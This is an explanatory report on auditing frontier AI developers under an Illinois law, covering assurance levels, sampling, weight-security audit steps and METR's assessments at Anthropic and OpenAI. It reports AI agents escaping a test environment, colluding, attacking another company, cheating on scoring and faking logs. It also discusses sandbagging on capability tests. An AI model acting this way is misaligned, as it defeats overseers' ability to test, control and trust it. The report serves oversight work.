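Even an error rate just under 5 percent may be too high, because in a log of 100,000 alerts it would mean that staff had mishandled almost 5,000. Random sampling is also poor at finding rare but serious failures. If one approval in 1,000 is missing, a sample of 59 has only about a 6 percent chance of including a missing one. Auditors should therefore check all the most dangerous cases, such as every release of a model above a threshold, and sample the routine ones.

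The calculation also assumes that every record had an equal chance of selection. It fails if Alder chooses the 59 records or if some records are missing. Suppose Alder updated its models 1,060 times in a year and filed a proper approval for 1,000 updates. It made the other 60 without approval and kept no approval record for them. The true exception rate is 5.7 percent, but an auditor could read all 1,000 approvals and find nothing wrong.

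The auditor can fix this by sampling from the logs of the computers that run the models instead. If the auditor picks 59 updates from those logs and asks to see the approval for each, there is about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 60. This works only if the logs are complete, and a company that wanted to deceive its auditor could alter them too.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

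A central question in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is how far an auditor should go to rule out such deception. The proposal, by 48 authors, came out in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. It defines frontier AI auditing as work in which independent outsiders thoroughly check developers' claims about safety and security and judge the developers' systems and conduct against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to non-public information.

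The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights
- harm from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover harm from people's interaction with AI. The same is probably true of the Illinois law, which uses almost identical definitions.

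Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. A developer's best-known chatbot may have strong safeguards while an internal model with wider permissions has few. A safe model can also become dangerous when engineers connect it to new tools.

The authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

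| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
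| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspections at short notice, checks on the hardware, several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026, but says that with large investments AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

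Illinois does not specify an assurance level. One example of an AAL-2 conclusion in the proposal is "the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is close to what an Illinois auditor has to establish. AAL-1 seems too weak for that, since the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value and concentrates on one system. But both levels involve testing models, which the Illinois act does not expressly allow the auditor to do. An Illinois audit could therefore examine company records as thoroughly as AAL-2 requires but do less technical testing than AAL-1 involves.

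A thorough audit, at AAL-2, might cost $1 million or more, while the maximum penalty in Illinois for a first violation, such as not having an audit at all, is $1 million.

### Models that change between audits

Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. They propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review major events such as new releases when they happen, and automatically monitor the daily behaviour of live systems. A certificate would become invalid when the facts behind it changed.

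Because the yearly Illinois audit mainly concerns past compliance, its conclusions are less likely to become outdated by rapid change than a verdict on safety would be. If an auditor finds that Alder's filter blocks 98 percent of dangerous requests, that may stop being true after the next update, whereas a finding that Alder followed its release procedure throughout 2028 stays true whatever Alder does in 2029.

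The delay still matters. Anthropic let employees begin using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If an auditor had finished examining the company on 31 January, no auditor would have had to look at that decision until the following year. An auditor can at least sample records from every month, so that a company cannot rely on behaving well only in the weeks before the visit.

### Models that behave differently when tested

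A model may be able to tell that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could follow its procedure exactly, record a low score and release the model without extra safeguards. The auditor would find no deviation from the procedure, even though the score understated the model's dangerous abilities.

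To check whether a model is holding back in tests, known as sandbagging, developers can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, make tests harder to distinguish from real tasks, and study its internal activity. None of these methods can yet prove that a model is doing its best. Brundage and colleagues include investigations of sandbagging from AAL-2 upwards, partly because these investigations require access to a model's inner workings.

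An Illinois auditor can check whether a developer did any such work that it committed to in its framework. If the framework does not mention the problem, the auditor has no commitment to check. The act requires recommendations only on how the developer can improve its compliance, though the auditor may also recommend better tests.

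## How could an auditor check a developer's security claims?

An auditor could find every copy of a developer's model weights, work out who can access them, check settings and logs against the company's promises, interview staff, and have a team try to steal the weights. These steps can uncover broken promises and weak defences, but they cannot prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal the weights. They also give the auditor information that would be useful to a thief.

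### What developers promise about their weights

OpenAI wrote its framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules, and released it in late May 2026, CIO Dive reported. Google appears to use one document for both its voluntary and its legal commitments. Anthropic has separate documents for each. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained that its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of model weights, is its official framework under the law, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An Illinois auditor would therefore test the compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would matter mainly if Anthropic misled the public about keeping it.

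The table compares OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Document | Promise about weights | Attackers it covers | What makes it hard to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 53 framework | Encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multifactor login, approval by several people and detailed logs | Not specified | Some measures are only examples |
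| Google, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | "Security Level 2+" for models that could cause severe harm through misuse; SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research | At Level 2+, insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments | Google may decide that a lower level is adequate |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls" | See below | Specific controls may change if the new ones are at least as strong |

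OpenAI's promises are the easiest of these to check, because an auditor can see whether encryption is on. Google's are more informative about the threat. For example, Google accepts that governments might want to steal models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, but judges that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much. However, Google has adopted RAND's goals without RAND's lists of measures, so an auditor would have to decide what counts as SL3. Google may also accept a lower level if it matches the security that other companies apply to similar models. Google's auditor would have no access to those companies' systems, so it could check that Google made the comparison but could hardly check whether the comparison was correct.

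Google strengthened its security promise in April 2026. Earlier versions of its framework recommended plain SL2 for dangerous misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI. In August, OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

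Anthropic weakened its promises twice. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company first applied a set of safeguards called ASL-3 to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That same month, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a government's control, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

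The change makes the meaning of "insider" important. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a competent espionage team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google could extract weights from a machine in its own data centre. Anthropic's standard does not cover that theft if a cloud provider's employees count as sophisticated insiders, but if they count as outsiders, Anthropic may have promised more than it can deliver. An auditor would have to settle the definition before testing anything.

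In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It now recommends roughly SL4 protection for the most dangerous models, but does not commit to reaching that level alone. The company argues that if a careful developer stops to add protections while its rivals continue, the least careful developers will set the pace of development. This argument is weaker for theft than for other risks, because the company with the most capable model has the weights most worth stealing, whatever its rivals do.

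Meta and xAI also replaced their frameworks in 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine AI companies and advised Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. The index also found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the new framework took effect.

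### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

OpenAI also cites two common kinds of outside assurance, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification.

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountants assess the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. To test this, the accountants might pick 25 new employees and check that a manager approved each one's access. The report lists the tests and any exceptions, but companies usually show it only to customers and others who agree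 to keep it confidential.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company chooses which parts of its business to include, assesses their risks and selects controls. It must explain which of the standard's 93 reference controls it has adopted or left out. A certification body reviews the documents, then checks that staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. It shows that the company has a working process for finding and treating risks, but the company decides how much risk to accept.

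A company can hold both and still be unable to stop a state-backed attacker, for several reasons:

- The computers that train its models may be outside the scope of either assessment.
- A SOC 2 report can leave out the controls that a cloud provider operates.
- The assessors check that controls are running, but do not usually try to defeat them. Twenty-five properly approved accounts are no obstacle to a hacker who has found an unknown flaw in the company's remote-access software.
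- Neither the SOC 2 criteria nor the ISO standard specifies how strong an attacker the defences must withstand.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft, which ran the email service, had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification for its cloud services.

An auditor should still ask for the full SOC 2 report and the ISO documents. If they cover the systems that hold the model weights, the auditor can rely on them for routine matters, such as whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave, and spend more time on how the weights are protected from theft. The auditor should also distinguish certification from being "aligned with" a standard, a phrase OpenAI uses for several ISO standards, because a company can align itself with a standard without any outside check.

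### A security audit in five steps

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier examples, copies OpenAI's promise into its own framework. Alder promises to encrypt its unreleased weights, monitor them continuously and restrict access to them, "e.g." by having several people approve each request and by keeping detailed logs.

The auditor first has to settle what this means. Because of the "e.g.", Alder could argue that approval by several people is only an example and that it never promised this for every copy. But Alder's internal rules require two people's approval each time an employee opens or copies weights. The auditor uses that rule as the test and asks Alder to agree to it before anyone looks at the evidence. Alder also agrees to interviews and an attack test, which the Illinois act does not expressly guarantee.

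Alder's security team lists 14 copies of its unreleased models. To check the list, the auditor watches engineers search all of the company's storage, including backups and rented cloud accounts, for very large files. Each full copy takes up 2 terabytes, and few other files are that big. The search finds two more copies, one in a forgotten backup and one on a test server, bringing the total to 16. The auditor also compares the inventory with Alder's storage bills, because a hidden copy still costs money to store. These checks could miss a copy that someone has split into thousands of small files, and they cannot find one that has already left the company.

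**Access.** The auditor then lists everyone who can read each copy. Alder names 12 employees. Its permission records also show nine administrators who could grant themselves access, as well as three automated programs. One administrator can also edit the approval software and so could bypass the two-person rule alone. The cloud provider's technicians can physically reach the machines. This review identifies who could take the weights under Alder's settings, but not who could take them by exploiting a software flaw.

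**Settings and logs.** The auditor finds that 15 of the 16 copies are encrypted and the forgotten backup is not. The logs record 212 times in the past year that an employee opened or copied weights, few enough for the auditor to check every one. The auditor finds two approvals for 209 of them but only one for each of the other three, which all happened on the same night in August.

Logs are useful only if a thief cannot change them, so the auditor checks that Alder immediately sends them to a system that its ordinary administrators cannot alter. A slow theft can be hard to spot even in accurate logs. If Alder's systems send out 50 terabytes a day, a thief who sends out a 2-terabyte copy over 30 days adds only about 67 gigabytes, or 0.13 percent, to each day's traffic.

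**Interviews.** The auditor asks two engineers separately about the night in August. Both say a model had stopped working and the second approver was asleep, so they used an emergency account that needs only one approval. The whole team shares the account's password. Interviews are a good way to discover such workarounds, which rarely appear in official documents. But an engineer who has done something worse may keep quiet, so the auditor should check what people say against the records.

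**Attack test.** Finally, a specialist team attempts a theft. Alder and the team agree in writing which systems it may attack, on what dates, and who can stop the test. The team may not touch customers' data, bribe staff or attack the cloud provider. Its target is a dummy file of random numbers, with the same size and protection as a real model, so that success does not expose any weights. (In 2024 Anthropic planned to use fake model weights for a different purpose, as bait to detect intruders.)

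The team starts with an ordinary engineer's laptop and finds the emergency account within two days. It then copies the file at 100 megabytes per second, which takes about five and a half hours. Alder's monitoring raises an alert after 40 minutes, but nobody responds for nine hours.

This success proves that a thief could have used the same route. A failure would have shown only that one team did not get in within the agreed time and limits. A private auditor cannot realistically imitate a foreign intelligence service that spends years on one operation, but the auditor can go through RAND's list of 38 attack methods and report which ones the team did not try.

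The auditor would probably report the unencrypted backup and the three single approvals as deviations. If the backup held a model already on sale, Alder might argue that its promise about "unreleased" weights did not apply. The slow response did not clearly break the promise of "continuous monitoring", since the monitoring worked, but the auditor could still criticise the response in the assessment of internal controls.

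### When the audit itself creates a risk

After this work, the auditor knows where Alder keeps its weights, which administrator could bypass the approval rule and how to steal a model in two days. An audit firm with several developers as clients might hold similar notes on all of them, which would make it an attractive target for hackers. In 2017 the accounting and audit firm Deloitte confirmed that intruders had got into its email system. Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model leaked through outsiders whom the developers had trusted.

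Tests can also harm third parties. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a hacking evaluation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta's evaluation partner, Irregular, had failed to block the model's internet access. The evaluation tested the model's abilities, not Meta's security, but an auditor who used an AI model to attempt a theft would run the same risk.

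Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests after its models reached real systems. It has since resumed them with stronger isolation, live monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Such requirements are sensible, but they also give a developer more control over who tests it and how.

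To prevent leaks, the auditor could read sensitive records only at the developer's offices, so that the records never reach the audit firm's computers. But if the auditor has to use the developer's machines, the developer can see which files the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects. To avoid this, the auditor could bring a laptop and keep it in a locked room on site until the audit ends.

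Limits on what an auditor may copy leave less for a thief to find, but they also prevent others from checking the auditor's work later. The developer could keep the evidence while the auditor keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. In a dispute, the auditor could tell whether the developer had produced the original. The fingerprint would not help if the developer had destroyed the file.

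Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These auditors could also have government security clearances, which require a background investigation. But in the United States, getting a clearance generally requires a government sponsor and usually citizenship. Requiring clearances would shrink an already small pool of experts and give the federal government a say in who audits. The lead auditor might also have to certify conclusions based on evidence that only cleared colleagues had seen.

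Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. Fewer people would then know the secrets, but the auditor would have to trust the AI system's work, which would be a problem if the developer had built the system.

Redaction withholds the most information from the public. Naming the server with the unencrypted backup would help a thief, but if the whole finding were blacked out, readers couldn't use it to judge whether Alder keeps its promises. Alder could instead publish the number, type and duration of the failures, and whether it has fixed them, without names, locations or methods. For example, it could write, "One of 16 copies lacked encryption for seven months. Alder has since encrypted it." Brundage and colleagues propose also giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

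Timing can reduce the need for redaction. In Illinois, the 30-day publication period begins when the developer receives the report. The auditor could warn Alder about the emergency account immediately and deliver the report after Alder has closed the account. Alder might use the delay to argue for softer wording, so the report should include the dates of the warning and the repair.

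## Who can audit frontier developers today?

An Illinois auditor will need to understand frontier models, check whether a company follows its own procedures, and test how well it protects its model weights. No type of organisation is strong in all three areas today. Many of the outside experts on dangerous AI abilities work at small nonprofits and government institutes, which have examined particular risks at developers' invitation. Accounting firms have far more staff and long experience checking compliance, but they have less experience with AI safety.

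### The organisations and what they lack

| Type of body | What it offers | What it lacks for an Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluators | Tests of models, and knowledge of how such tests go wrong | Staff; practice in checking a whole company's compliance |
| Government institutes | Expert testing, with help from security agencies | A business of auditing companies for a fee |
| Standards institutes | Methods for auditing frontier developers | Teams that carry out audits |
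| Accounting and consulting firms | Large workforces; rules on evidence and documentation | Specialists in frontier model safety |
| Security testers | Attempts to break into networks | Expertise in most other parts of a framework |
| Algorithm auditors | Experience of auditing AI systems against rules | A public record of work at frontier developers |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has probably published more work from inside frontier developers than any other technical evaluator. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

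Other evaluators are more specialised. SecureBio works on biological risks, Apollo Research on deception by AI models, and Goodfire on how models work internally. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access.

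Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access" in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Government institutes can do work that few private firms could match, such as AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network. But AISI has no legal power over American developers and does not sell audits. An Illinois auditor could use its test results as evidence.

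Miles Brundage, the first author of the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on how audits should be done but does not offer them to clients. Security firms such as Irregular and SpecterOps could run an attack test like the one in the Alder example, but securing model weights is only one of the ten subjects in an Illinois framework.

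BABL AI belongs to an older field, which audits the algorithms that businesses and governments use. It has audited and certified AI systems since 2018, according to Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*. Its chief executive, Shea Brown, is a founding member of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Algorithm auditors know how to turn a rule into a check and document the result. But typical work in the field, such as testing hiring software for bias, does little to prepare them to judge how well a company tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons.

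The most likely auditor under Illinois law is therefore a partnership. An accounting firm could examine approvals and logs, while contractors who specialise in biology, security and AI behaviour handle the rest of the audit. Anthropic already uses Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio.

### How many auditors are there, and what do they cost?

There seems to be no public count of people qualified to audit a frontier developer, and there is no agreement on what would qualify them. Frontier AI auditors have no training or licence equivalent to those of accountants, who pass standard examinations and can lose their licences for bad work. Membership of a professional association does not serve the same purpose.

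METR's work gives a rough idea of the staff required. Its assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, and dealt with one main subject. If a full Illinois audit took four times as much work, it would need 110 person-weeks. If the act covers a dozen companies, as the law firm Akerman estimates, a year's audits would take 1,320 person-weeks. METR's 25 technical staff would need about 53 weeks to do them, with no holidays or other work.

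The shortage looks smaller if ordinary auditors can do most of the checking. If only a quarter of the work required specialists, that quarter would occupy about seven of them full-time for a year. But those seven would have to cover several fields, and audit firms would compete with developers to hire them. During METR's assessment, Anthropic offered a job to one of the people working on it, who declined.

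Audit prices are also uncertain. The cost ranges in *Frontier AI Auditing* are estimates, and no audit firm appears to have published a fee for this work. METR does not charge the companies it assesses, so its assessments do not provide a market price either.

There also seem to be no published figures on insurance for auditors. If an audit firm certifies that Alder followed its security practices, and a thief then uses a weakness the firm should have found, investors who relied on the report might sue the firm. A large accounting firm could probably pay such a claim, but it might bankrupt a nonprofit with 30 employees. Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and this field has none.

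### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for catastrophic risk because a developer that uses its models to help build new ones may produce models with dangerous abilities before its safeguards are ready.

METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The test scores included those of unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It had not asked to try the models itself, and the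 access it received exceeded its expectations, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and not all of its members agreed with the conclusion.

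Part of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

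METR gave little weight to what employees said about their own speed. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster. As Brinsa points out, a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail. An auditor who relied on such a poll could have overstated the company's acceleration sixfold.

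Readers cannot fully check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For instance, readers can learn that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but not what the estimates were.

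Anthropic said it redacted the report to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But the public has to trust that Anthropic removed only what it needed to protect that information. Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress could subpoena the full report.

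Anthropic also limited the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR could disclose the change but could not reverse it.

### METR's review of the August risk report

During the same project, METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August 2026. The report dealt with whether AI was accelerating the company's research enough to cross an early warning threshold. METR could read a private version as well as the public one.

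The public version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

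In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This comes closer to a compliance finding than anything in the larger assessment, because METR compared a public statement with the evidence behind it. An Illinois auditor, who may also read unredacted versions, could have to make the same comparison when checking for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could answer that 1.97 is less than 2, and the auditor would then have to decide whether leaving out the doubt misled readers about something important.

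METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, finding that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. The review shows that an evaluator can criticise a company that gives it access, even when the company could refuse to invite it back.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

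In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published its own 37-page report and the two nonprofits published a 91-page analysis.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions with the company, on topics such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI proposed one of the seven, on whether the design of the test had contributed. It also set the period for investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier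 incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem.

OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

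They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some of their tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which had pushed them towards cheating. Agents had faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, always on a small scale.

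Auditors normally assume that a log is accurate unless an employee has tampered with it. In METR's investigation, the subjects had experimented with falsifying the logs, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases.

The return visits greatly improved the work. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for agents that used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts. The team then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded from the results that the agents in its data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. An Illinois auditor could use the same technique to check whether a developer has handed over complete records.

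Three people could not have read all this material in six days, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The team gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model through a programming interface. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

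Using GPT-5.6 Sol made the investigators dependent on OpenAI, and it also meant that a model was analysing misconduct by copies of itself, which made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

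The credits alone would have cost as much as some of the complete audits estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An evaluator without free credits would need a much larger budget or have to examine a smaller sample. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* mentions the $400,000 alongside a bill on designating verification organisations. Such costs could be a serious obstacle for those organisations.

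Like Anthropic, OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reported that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed beyond what the text noted. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also disclosed that it had considered whether harsh treatment would discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected how it edited the report, though it stood by its conclusions.

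### How these assessments differ from a compliance audit

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much faster is research becoming, and is AI the cause? | How and why did the agents behave as they did? | Has the developer substantially complied with Section 10? |
| Standard | METR's own judgement | METR's own judgement | The act and the developer's framework |
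| Timing | One project of eleven weeks | Six days after an incident | Yearly from 2028 |
| Basis of access | Anthropic's agreement | OpenAI's agreement | Legal duty to supply "reasonably necessary" materials |
| Payment from developer | Free tokens only | Free credits only | Fee allowed, if independent of the result |

METR's work was broader than a compliance audit in one respect, because METR assessed a risk whether or not the company had promised anything about it. A developer could comply fully with its framework while its research accelerated dangerously, and an Illinois auditor would have to report the acceleration only if it bore on one of the developer's obligations.

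A company that grants access voluntarily can influence what outsiders examine. OpenAI excluded its own safeguards and remedies from the investigation, and Anthropic withdrew the check on computing. If an Illinois developer's framework promised a certain share of computing for safety research, the developer could not remove that promise from the audit halfway through the year. The auditor would have to report on it or explain why the evidence was missing.

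The legal right to materials does not make an Illinois auditor better informed in every way. The act does not guarantee interviews, which helped METR understand both companies' data. Staff may also be more candid when access is voluntary, because those who want an investigation to succeed will point out records that an outsider would not know to request. METR praised OpenAI's researchers for doing much of this.

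The difference in timing matters most for problems that nobody has announced. OpenAI invited METR after the attack was public. A yearly audit would also cover years when no problem was announced, and might find the missed alert that preceded an incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a similar but voluntary pilot, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Other large developers did not take part, but a law can cover developers that would never volunteer.

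In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR cannot act as a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The point about authority is correct for voluntary assessments. But in Illinois, a developer could not lawfully go without an auditor, although it could still replace its auditor the following year.

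### Are audit requirements premature?

The California Chamber of Commerce has objected that AI auditing lacks objective standards. Without them, a company cannot know in advance what an auditor will accept, and a reader cannot tell whether a favorable report means the company was careful or the auditor was lenient. Trade groups made a similar argument against SB 315.

People outside industry also raise this objection. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's OpenAI investigation, worried in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A model may score well on a test of good behaviour because it learned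 in training to pass such tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that experts agree little about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

Supporters of audits reply that a legal requirement would create demand for audits, which would lead to standards. An accounting firm has little reason to train 20 people in AI safety while no company has to hire them. Once a dozen companies must buy an audit every year, the firms will compare methods, clients will complain about inconsistent ones, and a professional body will have practices to codify. Financial auditing developed partly this way. US law began requiring audited accounts from many public companies in the 1930s, and the accounting profession adopted its "generally accepted auditing standards" in the late 1940s. But accountants had already been auditing companies for decades, so they started with more experience than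 frontier AI auditors have.

The objection is much stronger against some kinds of audit than others. If a law required auditors to certify that a model will not escape human control, Cotra's doubts would probably be decisive, because auditors could not reliably reach that conclusion. But Illinois mainly requires auditors to check whether companies did what they promised. An auditor could discover that Alder released a model before turning on its filter, for example, without a settled science of AI risk.

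METR's reports also show that some conventions can develop before they are required. Several open with a statement on whether the company's redactions affected the conclusions, which lets readers compare assessments. An Illinois auditor could adopt that practice now. It would be harder to agree on how many records to examine, what counts as a material deviation and when to refuse to sign. METR's projects give little guidance on those points because METR did not have to decide whether a company had complied.

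Demand alone may also produce the wrong standards. Developers would prefer cheap, predictable audits, and auditors would find it easiest to check documents. If the profession developed around those preferences, auditors could consistently confirm that committees had met but learn little about whether their decisions were sound. Public guidance before 2028 and published criticism of the first reports would make that less likely.

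## Do required audits work when the company chooses and pays the auditor?

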